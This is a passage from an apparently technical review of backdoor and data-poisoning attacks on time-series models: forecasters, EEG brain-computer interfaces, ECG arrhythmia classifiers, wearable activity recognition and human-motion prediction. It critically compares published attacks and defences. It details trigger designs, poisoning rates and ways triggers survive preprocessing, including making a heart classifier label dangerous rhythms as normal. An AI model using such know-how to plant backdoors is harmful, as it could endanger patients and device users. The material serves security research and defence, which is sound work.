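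Xiang and colleagues tested BadTime on seven datasets and six networks. Its attack error averaged 0.288 over all 42 combinations, 57% lower than BackTime's 0.673, and was lower than BackTime's in every combination. BadTime's average clean error was only 0.7% above that of clean models. Its average attack error varied by network, from 0.189 for iTransformer to 0.400 for Autoformer.

The next table shows longer forecasts on ETTh1 with TimesNet. Since the readings are hourly, 720 steps are 30 days.

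| Forecast length | Steps with the pattern | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 52 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 105 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 184 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 396 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BadTime's longest forecast has 720 steps. The attacker's pattern fills the first 55%, and the rest should follow the real data. The attack error covers both parts, so it mixes the attacker's success with ordinary forecasting accuracy. The error rises by half as the forecast lengthens from 96 to 720 steps, which could mean that the model reproduces the pattern less well or that it forecasts the rest less accurately.

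BadTime remained effective when Xiang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the windows, but their main results use 10%. A low poisoning rate matters less for BadTime than for BackTime because BadTime's victim never sees the poisoned data.

BadTime became weaker with more target variables. On ETTh1, the attack error rose from 0.336 with one target variable to 0.512 with five of the seven. The attack also needs careful timing because each piece of the trigger has a fixed position relative to the start of the forecast. If a system makes a new forecast every hour, each piece is in the right place for only one forecast. BackTime's trigger design takes later windows into account through its weights, but the BadTime experiments do not test how the forecast changes as the trigger moves back through the history.

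### How fair is the comparison with BackTime?

In BackTime, the attacker only poisons data, and the victim then trains a new model with the ordinary loss. In BadTime, the attacker trains the victim's model, fits the trigger to that model and changes the loss. On classifiers, the same increase in access raised TSBA's average success rate from about 82% to 99%.

Xiang and colleagues' own component tests suggest that this access matters a great deal. All figures are for TimesNet on ETTh1, where BackTime's attack error was 0.750. The BadTime values are averages of three runs.

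| Version of BadTime | Attack error |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.312 |
| Random choice of windows | 0.408 |
| Random trigger positions | 0.435 |
| Trigger at the end of the history | 0.445 |
| Trigger copied from data, no further optimisation | 0.502 |
| Fixed random trigger | 0.525 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.561 |
| Random choice of variables | 0.589 |

Every reduced version of BadTime still beat BackTime. With a fixed random trigger and the rest of its method unchanged, BadTime kept about half of its improvement over BackTime. With the ordinary loss, its advantage fell from 58% to 25%, although the attacker could still fit the trigger to the victim's model.

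The test also disabled part of BackTime, which uses a graph to link the target variables to one another. The original experiments often had many targets (about 107 sensors on PEMS03). Xiang and colleagues gave BackTime the same single target variable as BadTime, so the graph had only one node and no similar variables to learn from. They also tuned two of BadTime's loss weights for each dataset and network, but describe no equivalent tuning for BackTime.

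As a result, BackTime hardly worked in this comparison. Its average attack error of 0.673 is only 7% below the clean models' 0.725, whereas in Lin and colleagues' tests it roughly halved the error. With Autoformer it did slightly worse than no attack. The 57% figure therefore compares BadTime with an attack that had mostly failed here. It supports the claim that an attacker who controls training can steer long forecasts, but it is weak evidence of which method designs better triggers.

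A fairer test would give both attacks the same access. The attacker could train a model on BackTime's triggers with BadTime's loss, or a victim could train normally on data that BadTime had poisoned. The second test would also show whether long forecasts are vulnerable to data poisoning alone, which remains uncertain.

The benefit of spreading the trigger over several variables is doubtful too. When Xiang and colleagues put the whole trigger into the single highest-scoring variable, the attack error was 0.363, against 0.336 with two variables, and repeated runs differ by about as much. Choosing the variables at random caused the largest loss in the table. This is only weak support for the graph attention layer, because two variables drawn at random from seven leave out the target variable 71% of the time, while BadTime's own choice usually includes it.

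There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the layer finds which variables influence which. Before scaling, each of its four attention heads scores the link from variable $i$ to target $j$ as

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(u_i + v_j),$$

where $u_i$ depends only on the first variable and $v_j$ only on the target. LeakyReLU is a function that always increases, so for any target the variables with the largest $u_i$ come first. Each head thus ranks the variables in the same order for every target. Averaging the four heads allows some differences between targets, but a direct measure such as the lagged correlation that BadTime already computes might serve the purpose better.

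### Traffic models and pretrained forecasters

Many of these experiments use traffic data, but the three attack papers tested only general-purpose forecasters, not specialised traffic models. Specialised models often use a map of the road network as well as the readings, so a false count at one junction can affect the forecast for the next. An attacker might be able to steer one road's forecast through a sensor on another, but connections to many sensors that haven't been tampered with could also weaken the trigger's effect.

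The closest evidence concerns adversarial examples. Liu and Liu (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, altered the inputs of traffic models trained on clean data and worsened their performance by up to 67.8% on two real datasets. Their attack did not involve the training data, however, and making a forecast wrong is easier than making it follow a chosen curve.

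Time-series foundation models are forecasters trained once on a large collection of series. Users apply them to their own data with little or no retraining. Other forecasters adapt a large language model to numerical series. In both cases many users depend on the same trained model, so a single backdoor could reach all of them.

No published backdoor attack seems to be designed for either kind. The three forecasting attacks that Xiang and colleagues list all use models trained for one dataset. *Mind the Intention* excludes forecasters based on language models, partly because of doubts about whether an attacker could feasibly plant a controllable link between trigger and target in them.

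*TimeGuard* offers some evidence that existing attacks also work on forecasters based on language models. Its defence raised the attack error on one such forecaster at least fivefold, while clean error changed by only 3.8%. So large an increase in attack error suggests that the undefended model had learned the backdoor. However, the model was trained on poisoned data for the task, so the result does not show that a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive until somebody used the model on new data.

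The classifier attacks suggest two possible routes. Jiang and colleagues' universal generator poisoned datasets it had not been trained on, and TrojanTime altered finished models without their training data. A forecaster would be harder to attack either way, because the trigger would have to produce a recognisable curve on series with different scales and sampling intervals. BadTime's way of spreading the trigger would also fail on a model that forecasts each variable separately, since a change in one series could not affect another's forecast.

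## Tests on recorded brain and heart signals

Brain and heart signals differ a great deal from person to person, so a trigger that a model learns from some people may not work on somebody new. Most benchmark tests don't measure this because they treat windows of signal as interchangeable. Several studies of backdoors in these signals train the model on one group of people and test it on someone outside it.

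### The signals and how systems prepare them

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, with one channel per electrode or electrode pair. A brain-computer interface (BCI) classifies this activity to operate a device such as a speller or a wheelchair. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an arrhythmia classifier sorts single beats or longer recordings by rhythm.

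A trigger has to survive the processing that these signals go through before they reach a model. A band-pass filter keeps a chosen range of frequencies and removes slow drift and fast noise. EEG systems often re-reference the channels too, for example by subtracting the average of all $C$ channels from each one:

$$x'_c = x_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} x_k$$

If an attacker adds the same pulse to every channel, the average across channels rises by the same amount, so subtracting that average from each channel removes the pulse completely. If the attacker adds it to only 20% of the channels, those channels keep 80% of its height, and the others gain an upside-down copy at 20% of its height.

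The system also cuts the signal into windows, often at a fixed time after a cue such as a flash on a screen. An attacker who cannot see the cue doesn't know where each window starts.

### A repeating pulse

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, used a trigger that requires little knowledge of the signal. Their "narrow period pulse" switches on briefly at regular intervals. Its only parameters are the interval between pulses, the fraction of that interval for which the pulse is on, and the pulse's height. They chose it because it resembles common electrical interference, which an attacker might be able to introduce while the electrodes are recording, but in their experiments they added it to data files.

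The attacker in this study only poisons data. They add the pulse to recordings from one person, give them all the target label and put them in the training set, where they amount to about 10% of the clean data. The victim then trains a model and tests it on someone whose recordings are in neither the poisoned nor the clean training data.

Meng and colleagues used three public datasets. In the first, 16 people used a speller, and the model detected from their EEG whether the speller had made an error. In the second, 14 people imagined moving their right hand or both feet. In the third, eight people watched flashing images, and the model detected the P300, a brain response to the image they were waiting for.

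The table shows two models' results with the strongest pulse. EEGNet is a small convolutional network designed for EEG, and the other is a traditional method that combines channels with a spatial filter and then applies logistic regression.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Pulse success, clean model | Pulse success, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
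| Speller errors | EEGNet | 64.8% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| Speller errors | Traditional | 65.1% | 66.3% | 7.5% | 96.2% |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 62.9% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Imagined movement | Traditional | 54.4% | 50.1% | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| P300 | EEGNet | 66.8% | 66.5% | 0.7% | 98.4% |
| P300 | Traditional | 63.7% | 61.3% | 8.1% | 99.5% |

The clean-model column is the control that Jiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues left out of their benchmark tests. It shows that the pulse has little effect on a model that has not learned it, so the backdoor accounts for most of the success. The gap between the clean and backdoored models was smaller with DeepCNN, a larger network. On speller errors, the pulse succeeded 28.3% of the time on the clean DeepCNN and 98.7% on the backdoored one.

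EEGNet classified only about two thirds of the P300 windows correctly, so it must have mislabeled many of them even without a pulse. A clean success rate of 0.7% is therefore only possible if Meng and colleagues left out windows that the model already assigned to the target class.

The pulse's height was 30% of the signal's standard deviation for speller errors, 150% for imagined movement and 1% for the P300. The 1% figure may understate the pulse's strength, because drift in the raw signal can inflate the standard deviation before the band-pass filter removes the drift. For speller errors, reducing the height from 30% to 10% cut the attack's success rate against EEGNet from 90.8% to 16.6%.

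A very weak pulse can also reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. On the P300 data, the weakest pulse lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 56.3% for EEGNet and from 63.8% to 48.0% for the traditional method, probably because poisoned training examples are just mislabelled data to a model that can't detect the pulse.

### Fewer channels and unknown timing

Meng and colleagues also added the pulse to a random 10, 20 or 30% of the channels, which would let part of it survive average re-referencing. They report that this worked about as well as using every channel, or better. On imagined movement, the traditional method's success rate rose from about 25% with all channels to 87% with 10% of them. This makes sense because the method relies on differences between channels, and an identical pulse on all of them creates none. But on the P300 data, using fewer channels reduced DeepCNN's success rate from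 98.7% to 57.3%.

To deal with unknown timing, the researchers shifted the pulses by a random fraction of the interval in each poisoned recording. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did on clean models. The trigger repeats several times a second, so an attacker can leave it running and every window will contain some pulses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review by the same research group, calls the pulse the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces so far. The attacker doesn't need to know the particular window, its start time or its later readings, or design a separate pulse for each channel.

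*EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, halved the poisoned data to 5% and replaced the imagined-movement dataset with a four-class one. Poisoning 4% of the data was generally enough for an average attack success rate of 60% on speller errors and imagined movement, and 1% was enough for 80% on the P300. Stronger preprocessing, including a method that reconstructs segments containing artefacts, had little effect in most cases.

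Retraining the model on a small amount of data from the test person raised its accuracy and made the backdoor less reliable, but did not remove it. This matters because many brain-computer interfaces need calibration for each user anyway.

Researchers disagree about how visible the pulse is. Meng and colleagues say that their altered EEG looked normal, while Liu, Song and colleagues, who later designed the Professor X attack, call the pulse "non-stealthy" because it changes the spectrum noticeably. The second view is easier to support mathematically, because a regularly repeating pulse puts its energy at multiples of its repetition rate. A program that searched long recordings for evenly spaced spectral lines would have a good chance of finding the pulse, but it would probably also flag ordinary interference from equipment.

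### A filter as the trigger

The trigger in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* is a filter instead of an added pulse. The filter is a matrix $W$ that mixes the channels. If $x$ is a window with one row per channel, the triggered window is

$$x' = Wx.$$

Suppose two channels read 10 and 4. A filter that adds 5% of the second channel to the first, and subtracts 5% of the first from the second, changes the readings to 10.2 and 3.5. If the channels later read 2 and 8, the same filter gives 2.4 and 7.9. The change at each moment is $(W-I)x$, where $W$ is the filter's matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $x$ is the vector of original readings. The filter is fixed, but the change depends on the signal and shrinks when the signal is quiet. A model can learn to recognise the altered relationship between channels even though no waveform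 repeats from one window to the next.

This design mixes the channels the same way at every moment, so it doesn't matter to an attacker where the window starts. If the system applies the same band-pass filter to all channels, filtering before or after the mixing gives the same result, so the altered relationship survives at the frequencies the filter keeps. Re-referencing is a bigger obstacle because it mixes the channels again.

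The attacker applies the filter to a small share of the training data before the victim trains on it. Applying the same filter to a new window then activates the backdoor. The attack worked on three datasets from different kinds of brain-computer interface.

The same work also uses such filters to fool cleanly trained models, so comparing with a clean model is especially important here.

### Triggers taken from real recordings

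Professor X, the attack of Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, gives each class its own trigger, so the attacker can choose any output. The trigger for a class is a real EEG window from that class. The attacker selects some electrodes and frequencies and moves the strength of those frequencies towards the trigger's:

$$A' = (1-\alpha)A_x + \alpha A_t$$

Here $A_x$ is the amplitude of a frequency in the clean window, $A_t$ is its amplitude in the trigger window and $\alpha$ is the trigger's weight in the blend. If the two amplitudes are 10 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the new amplitude is 18. The attack leaves the phases unchanged. The poisoning is clean-label because the attacker blends each class's trigger only into recordings of that class, such as a seizure trigger into seizure recordings.

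Liu and colleagues tested three tasks: recognising emotions in 15 people, imagined movement in nine and phases of epilepsy in 23. On each test window, they tried the trigger for every possible label, including the correct one. A model that ignored the triggers would give the same answer each time and match the target label exactly once, so it would score 33.3% with three classes and 25% with four. The figures below are for EEGNet.

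| Task | No-backdoor score | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success | Success with random electrodes and frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 33.3% | 47.7% | 53.5% | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Imagined movement | 25.0% | 32.7% | 32.3% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Epilepsy | 25.0% | 50.8% | 47.7% | 94.4% | 72.1% |

The perfect score on imagined movement means less than it seems to, because the clean model was barely better than guessing at that task. A model may learn a consistent trigger more easily when it can learn little from the ordinary signal.

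The last column is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do by poisoning data alone. In the full attack, a reinforcement-learning program chooses the electrodes and frequencies by repeatedly training a model on the victim's training set and scoring it on the test set. Someone who only contributes data has access to neither set. Choosing at random doesn't require that access, and it still worked most of the time.

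Liu and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 40% in one table and 10% in another for the same EEGNet results, so the amount of poisoned data is unclear. All the poisoned windows come from one person, whose recordings would make up roughly 5 to 17% of the training set if everyone contributed equally. The 40% may therefore be a share of that person's recordings rather than of the whole training set.

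They also filtered the data before training and testing, which Huang and colleagues did not do with FreqBack. The program normally gets a reward for choosing high frequencies, which are harder to see, and another for spreading its choices across the spectrum. Without the second reward, a filter that removed frequencies above 30 Hz reduced the attack's success on emotion from 85.9% to 33.3%, and on imagined movement from 100% to 25.0%. A model with no backdoor gets the same scores, so an ordinary filter can erase a frequency trigger completely. With the second reward, which lets an attacker plan for such a filter, the attack kept 89.2% and 100% success.

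Simple pulses remained competitive. When Liu and colleagues gave each class a pulse of a different height, success rates on EEGNet ranged from 77.8 to 82.5%. On the epilepsy data with DeepCNN, the pulses succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Professor X. A version of the filter attack adapted to several targets did no better than a model without a backdoor. In *Spatialspectral-Backdoor*, Li, Huang and colleagues base another EEG attack on the signal's spatial and spectral features.

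### Arrhythmia classifiers

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, reports one of the clearer data-poisoning experiments on ECG. Doctors had sorted the experiment's 8,528 recordings, taken with a portable single-lead device, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The victim's model was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a public competition on these data. The trigger was a short cosine wave, and the target label was atrial fibrillation.

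With 5% of the training data poisoned and a trigger lasting 2% of the recording, the classifier labeled 97.7% of triggered recordings as atrial fibrillation. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.1% to 83.1%. With 1% poisoned, the attack's success rate was 0%. The count must have excluded recordings that already showed atrial fibrillation, because a working classifier would have labeled some of those correctly.

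The experiment therefore concerns false alarms, not missed arrhythmias. *ECGadv* (2019), a study of adversarial examples on the same collection of recordings, describes the harm each error can do. A false detection of arrhythmia can lead to unnecessary consultations and treatment, or help someone commit fraud. If the classifier labels a real arrhythmia as normal, the patient may miss the best time for treatment.

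Wang and colleagues tested the more dangerous direction in their attack on pretrained models: they tried to make the models classify abnormal beats from the MIT-BIH database as normal. Before any defence, the attack succeeded on 91.3% of triggered beats with a one-dimensional network and 94.7% with a two-dimensional one. The rates were 98.4% and 99.8% on data they call external, but for ECG this was a held-out fifth of the same database, not recordings from another hospital.

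Their headline accuracy of 97.2% for time series appears to be the share of the original model's accuracy that the two-dimensional network kept. That network's actual accuracy on clean beats was 78.2%, and the one-dimensional network's was 90.8%.

Models that many groups download and adapt are becoming common for EEG as well. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes public models such as LaBraM, a brain-signal model, as a growing and unaddressed attack surface, but gives no experimental result to support this warning. Wang and colleagues' attack suggests how someone might plant a backdoor in such a model, but Meng and colleagues found that further training on a user's own data weakens a backdoor.

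### When hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. *SoK* repeated its ECG attack with 100 simulated participants, and the server chose 20 of them at random in each round. Without an attack, the shared model was 70.2% accurate.

| Share of participants poisoned | Success, 10% of their data altered | Success, 20% altered | Success, 40% altered |
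|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

*SoK* concludes that the attack's success rises consistently with both the share of participants who alter their data and the share of data they alter. The table supports this for the share of data, but the share of participants made little consistent difference unless they altered 40% of their data. Accuracy on clean recordings varied between 60.3% and 71.1%, so the attack lowered it by nearly ten points in some runs.

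Federated training was much harder to attack than ordinary training. When half the participants altered a tenth of their data, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time. If all participants hold equal amounts, this poisons 5% of the total data. Poisoning the same share succeeded 97.7% of the time when one party trained on everything. Averaging with honest participants probably dilutes the backdoor. The shared model was also less accurate to begin with, so it may have learned everything less well, including the trigger.

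### A dangerous rhythm labelled normal

None of these studies measured harm to a patient. They tested how models label recorded human signals, but nobody acted on the labels. The researchers also added their triggers after recording. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) used hardware to inject false beats while measuring a healthy volunteer, but it attacked a model trained on clean data.

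The consequences of a wrong label depend on the rest of the monitoring system. For example, a hospital patient might develop ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, at 180 beats a minute while a backdoored classifier labels each beat and the trigger is present throughout. If the trigger works on 91.3% of beats, the lower of Wang and colleagues' success rates, and each beat is an independent trial, an alarm that needs only one beat labelled abnormal has a 60% chance of sounding within ten beats, or about three seconds. An alarm that needs three such beats in a row has only about a 10% chance of sounding in a full minute. In practice, the trigger's failures would probably cluster, so it might work on nearly every beat in one patient and on few in another.

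If the arrhythmia alarm stays silent, the heart-rate alarm is the next check. A faint trigger doesn't hide the heartbeats, so a separate program that counts them should still find 180 a minute and raise an alarm. This check fails if the same compromised software also calculates the heart rate, or if staff have set the alarm limit too high.

A second sensor that doesn't use the ECG electrodes is a stronger safeguard, because an ECG trigger cannot affect it directly. A pulse oximeter on the finger measures blood flow with light, and a cuff or arterial line measures blood pressure. Any of these may show that the heart is pumping poorly, but a cuff that inflates every 15 minutes could be too slow.

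A nurse or technician can also catch the error by looking at the trace, which would still show fast, abnormal beats because a trigger small enough to escape notice leaves their shape mostly unchanged. The patient may also complain of dizziness or lose consciousness. On a well-staffed ward with several sensors, the backdoor is therefore more likely to delay treatment than to prevent it, although a delay of minutes can be fatal with this rhythm.

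A person who records a single-lead ECG at home has fewer of these protections. Atrial fibrillation may cause no symptoms, there may be no second sensor, and a doctor may never look at a recording that the software labelled normal. The error might then go unnoticed until a later ECG, a pulse check at a routine appointment or a stroke.

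## Tests on wearable and motion-sensor data

Motion signals, like brain and heart signals, vary widely between people. Phones and watches record them with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation about the same axes. Activity-recognition models use these readings to infer what the wearer is doing. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) lists fitness tracking, health monitoring and human-computer interaction among the uses of activity recognition. Researchers seem to have published only a few backdoor attacks on these models, and one of the most detailed does not alter the model's training.

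### From movement to a label

UCI HAR is a standard dataset for activity recognition. According to *iCTGAN* (2022), a study of defences for gait login, 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a phone at the waist during everyday activities. The phone took 50 readings a second, and the data is divided into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds. A classifier gives each window one of six labels: walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing or lying. A fall detector can work the same way, with "fall" as one of its labels.

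The laws of mechanics link the readings on different axes. A phone at rest measures only gravity, so its three acceleration readings always have a combined magnitude of 1 g. Suppose an upright phone reads 1 g on its vertical axis and 0 on the others. A trigger that adds 0.3 g to the vertical axis for a whole 2.56-second window corresponds to a phone that accelerates upwards throughout and ends up rising at 7.5 metres per second. A trigger that changes the readings to 0.95 g on the vertical axis and 0.3 g on a horizontal one corresponds to a phone tilted by about 17 degrees, which is ordinary. But if the phone tilts during the window, the gyroscope readings must also show the rotation. A cap on trigger size limits each reading separately, so it can't distinguish a possible movement from an impossible one.

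A watch can also slide around the wrist and a phone can turn in a pocket, so the same step can appear on different axes on different days. This doesn't affect a trigger that software adds to the readings, because the software can always write to the same axis. A trigger that someone performs as a movement would shift between axes, as the step does.

People move differently, so developers need recordings from many of them and may accept data from contributors they cannot check. A malicious contributor could plant a backdoor, or could change labels without adding a trigger, the attack studied in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022).

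### A change computed for each window

In the scenario of Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, a phone or watch sends its readings to a cloud service, which returns a label. The attacker alters the readings on the way. As in TSBA, a generator $G$ computes a separate change for each window $x$. The attacker trains it to minimise

$$L\big(C(x+G(x)),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,\|G(x)\|^2,$$

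where $C$ is the service's classifier, $y_t$ is the target label and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large changes.

Chathoth and Lee trained every classifier on clean data and then searched for changes to the input windows that made it misclassify them. Unlike a TSBA attacker, theirs alters neither the training data nor the model. Their paper calls this a backdoor, but the altered windows are adversarial examples by the definition used here. The results show how easily someone can exploit weaknesses that an activity classifier already has after training on clean data.

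The "black-box" label is doubtful too. Chathoth and Lee assume that the attacker sees only the service's answers, but their training procedure depends on how the classifier's output changes when each reading changes slightly. Calculating this normally requires the classifier's parameters. An attacker could estimate it by sending many queries or by using a surrogate model, but the paper describes neither method. The experiments may therefore have given the attacker more access than the threat model allows.

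The tests used three datasets: UCI HAR, MotionSense (one-second windows from 24 people carrying an iPhone) and a gait dataset from 118 people. The gait classifier compares two stretches of walking data and predicts whether they come from the same person, which a phone could use to identify its owner. The table gives success rates, with the average change per reading in brackets.

| Change to the readings | Gait | MotionSense | UCI HAR |
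|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 1 | 7% (0.50) | 20% (0.50) | 67% (0.50) |
| Fixed, size 1 | 39% (1.0) | 72% (1.0) | 67% (1.0) |
| Fixed, size 5 | 84% (5.0) | 81% (5.0) | 72% (5.0) |
| Some readings set to zero | 14% (1.92) | 3% (0.61) | 2% (0.28) |
| Generator | 91% (0.22) | 98% (0.08) | 97% (0.09) |

The generator changed the original readings by 12% on gait, 17% on MotionSense and 26% on UCI HAR. The attack's success rate stayed at 90% or above for every target label, but the average change on MotionSense was about 0.19 for the other five labels.

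The comparison provides little evidence about backdoor triggers because these classifiers had not trained on the fixed patterns or zeroed readings. Both can work as triggers when a model has trained on them. A better comparison would use an adversarial method such as PGD.

The small changes also depended on access to the classifier's training data, 70% of which was used to train the generator. When Chathoth and Lee used separate data, the average change on UCI HAR rose from about 0.1 to between 0.56 and 0.74, more than the random noise in the table. The attack's success rate stayed at 95% or above on the two activity datasets. On gait it ranged from 54%, when the generator had 10% of the data, to 81%, when it had 70%. But the 70% split left only 10% for training the classifier, with the other 20% used for testing, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker classifier.

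Two of the three defences tested look for traces of a planted rule. Activation clustering checks whether triggered windows form a separate group inside the network, and on UCI HAR they did not form one. Pruning left the attack's success rate at 98% and reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to as low as 92.9%. Neither result is surprising, since these classifiers contained no planted rule.

The third defence retrained the gait classifier on the generator's output. The classifier then labelled 94.1% of the old generator's samples correctly, but a new generator trained against it succeeded 87% of the time. *WearGuard* is designed specifically to defend against adversarial changes to wearable data.

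### Backdoors in synthetic sensor data

Recording people is slow and expensive, so some developers generate motion data instead. *WIMUSim* (Oishi, Birch and colleagues, 2025) uses a physics simulation to produce the readings that worn sensors would give during a recorded movement. Another approach is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic readings by removing a little noise at a time.

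In *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) attack a diffusion model that generates motion-sensor readings from written descriptions. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and their system uses a version adapted to motion readings. At each step of noise removal, the system scores the unfinished window of readings against the description and adjusts it to match better. A developer who has few recordings of older people could use this to generate more.

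The attacker changes the description, for example by giving the system a real recording of walking with the text "An old man is running". The resulting windows make up 10% of the activity classifier's training data. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker passes a new window through the same altered diffusion model, so the trigger is sample-specific.

Briston and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets of gestures and daily activities, using ten training examples per activity. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on Skoda (car-assembly movements), from 0.949 to 0.901 on hand gestures and from 0.933 to 0.873 on Opportunity (household activities). On Skoda, average attack success rose from 60% with five examples per activity to 90% with 20.

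It is unclear how much of this success comes from a backdoor. If the diffusion model makes a walking signal resemble running, a clean classifier would also label it "running". Briston and colleagues do not report how a clean classifier labels the altered windows or how far these windows differ from the originals. They tested no defences.

The threat to training data is still plausible. A buyer of real recordings can ask for the original files or a video of the session, but a synthetic window has no original to compare it with. As with other backdoors, testing the finished classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal the backdoor. A developer could keep the description that produced each synthetic window and check that it agrees with the label, which would catch a changed description but not changes to the generator's parameters. Training a second classifier without the synthetic data would help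 investigate a suspicious input, since only the first classifier could have learned a backdoor from that data.

An attacker might get around the mechanical checks by using a physics simulation. If the trigger were part of the simulated movement, the simulation would produce matching readings on every axis. None of these studies tested this.

### An arm movement as the trigger

*BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) presents an attack designed to be consistent with the mechanics of the body. It targets models that predict how a person will move. A robot working beside people could use these predictions to stay out of their way. The model receives 50 frames of a moving skeleton, each giving the 3D positions of its joints, and predicts the next 25 frames, which cover one second.

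The trigger is a left-arm movement from a real recording. The attacker rescales the recorded skeleton so that its bones have the same lengths as the victim's, then attaches the arm at the victim's shoulder:

$$\tilde X_j = X_0 + (S_j - S_0)$$

Here $X_0$ is the victim's shoulder position, $S_0$ and $S_j$ are the positions of the shoulder and of arm joint $j$ in the rescaled recording, and $\tilde X_j$ is the new position of that joint. The attacker repeats this for every input frame and leaves the rest of the body unchanged. To create the target, the attacker adds the whole body's movement over the next 25 frames of the source recording to the victim's last pose. For example, a person playing football appears to start walking.

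The attacker poisons only the data and doesn't know the victim's network. Xu and colleagues measured the average distance in millimetres between predicted and intended joint positions. The table gives this error for predictions one second ahead on two motion-capture datasets, with the LTD network tested on Human3.6M and the HRI network on CMU-Mocap.

| Training samples poisoned | Human3.6M, clean error | Human3.6M, attack error | CMU-Mocap, clean error | CMU-Mocap, attack error |
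|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.3 | 168.5 | 89.1 | 239.5 |
| 2% | 115.4 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 46.2 |
| 5% | 120.5 | 9.2 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 121.1 | 7.1 | 87.3 | 7.4 |
| 15% | 118.3 | 5.8 | 89.9 | 6.9 |

In the first row, a clean model given the trigger misses the target by 17 to 24 centimetres, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect. Retraining the backdoored model on 30% of the original clean data raised the attack error only to 21.7 mm on Human3.6M and 16.1 mm on CMU-Mocap.

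The attack error is 7 mm, against a clean error of 121 mm, because the model only has to memorise one movement, which is much easier than predicting what a person will do next. All the poisoned samples for a model come from one source recording, so the body makes the same movement every time, apart from rescaling.

To check that the poisoned samples looked natural, Xu and colleagues compared maximum acceleration, maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the average change in bone length. All three stayed close to the clean values; jerk on Human3.6M rose the most in absolute terms, from 72.7 to 75.7. However, a maximum can miss abrupt changes. Where the target begins, most joints switch in a single frame from the victim's speed to the source's, but this raises the maximum only if it exceeds the largest value already in the data. None of the three measures would detect an arm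 passing through the body.

### When many devices train one model

Activity data is personal, so developers may prefer federated learning, which leaves each person's data on their own phone. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) compared defences in federated learning with a central server and in a version without one, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. In the default setup, three of 20 participants were malicious and poisoned a quarter of their own data. On UCI HAR, the researchers used Neurotoxin, an attack that mainly changes parameters honest participants rarely alter, so later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

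With a central server, three of the defences limited the attack's success rate to between 16 and 21%. They probably removed the backdoor completely, because one window in six would get the target label anyway if the test included all six activities equally. Other defences allowed success rates of up to 84%. Without a server, one of the three successful defences failed, and the backdoor worked almost every time. Each participant receives only its neighbours' models and has little to compare them with. As the backdoor spreads, it also contaminates the participant's own model, which is then no longer a useful reference.

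The attack's peak success without any defence also depended on how participants were connected, ranging from 65.3% in a network of 50 participants with ten neighbours each to 97.8% in a ring. Two defences, ABALANCE and UBAR, worked on all six connection patterns. Bouchiha and colleagues designed ABALANCE, which rejects models that are too far from the participant's own and adapts this distance limit to the models it receives. UBAR reduced the accuracy of the worst-affected honest participant to 76% in another test.

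These rates are higher than the 42% success rate in the federated ECG experiment, where attackers poisoned about the same share of the total data. But Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest success rate among the honest participants, and their attackers manipulate the model updates as well as the data.

The experiment represents phones only loosely. Its model takes in 561 numbers computed from each window of the sensor signal, rather than the signal itself. An attacker who edits these numbers directly could produce a combination that no signal would give, such as an average above the maximum. The model also never receives the readings in order, which weakens the researchers' explanation that the attack exploits the timing of movements. The participants are artificial too, because the researchers divided the dataset among them at random, with uneven mixtures of activities, whereas a real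 phone would mostly hold one person's data.

A backdoor could also reach many devices through a shared pretrained model. Zhao and Wang (2025) study attacks on activity models of this kind in *Data-Free Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition Models*.

### Could a person perform the trigger?

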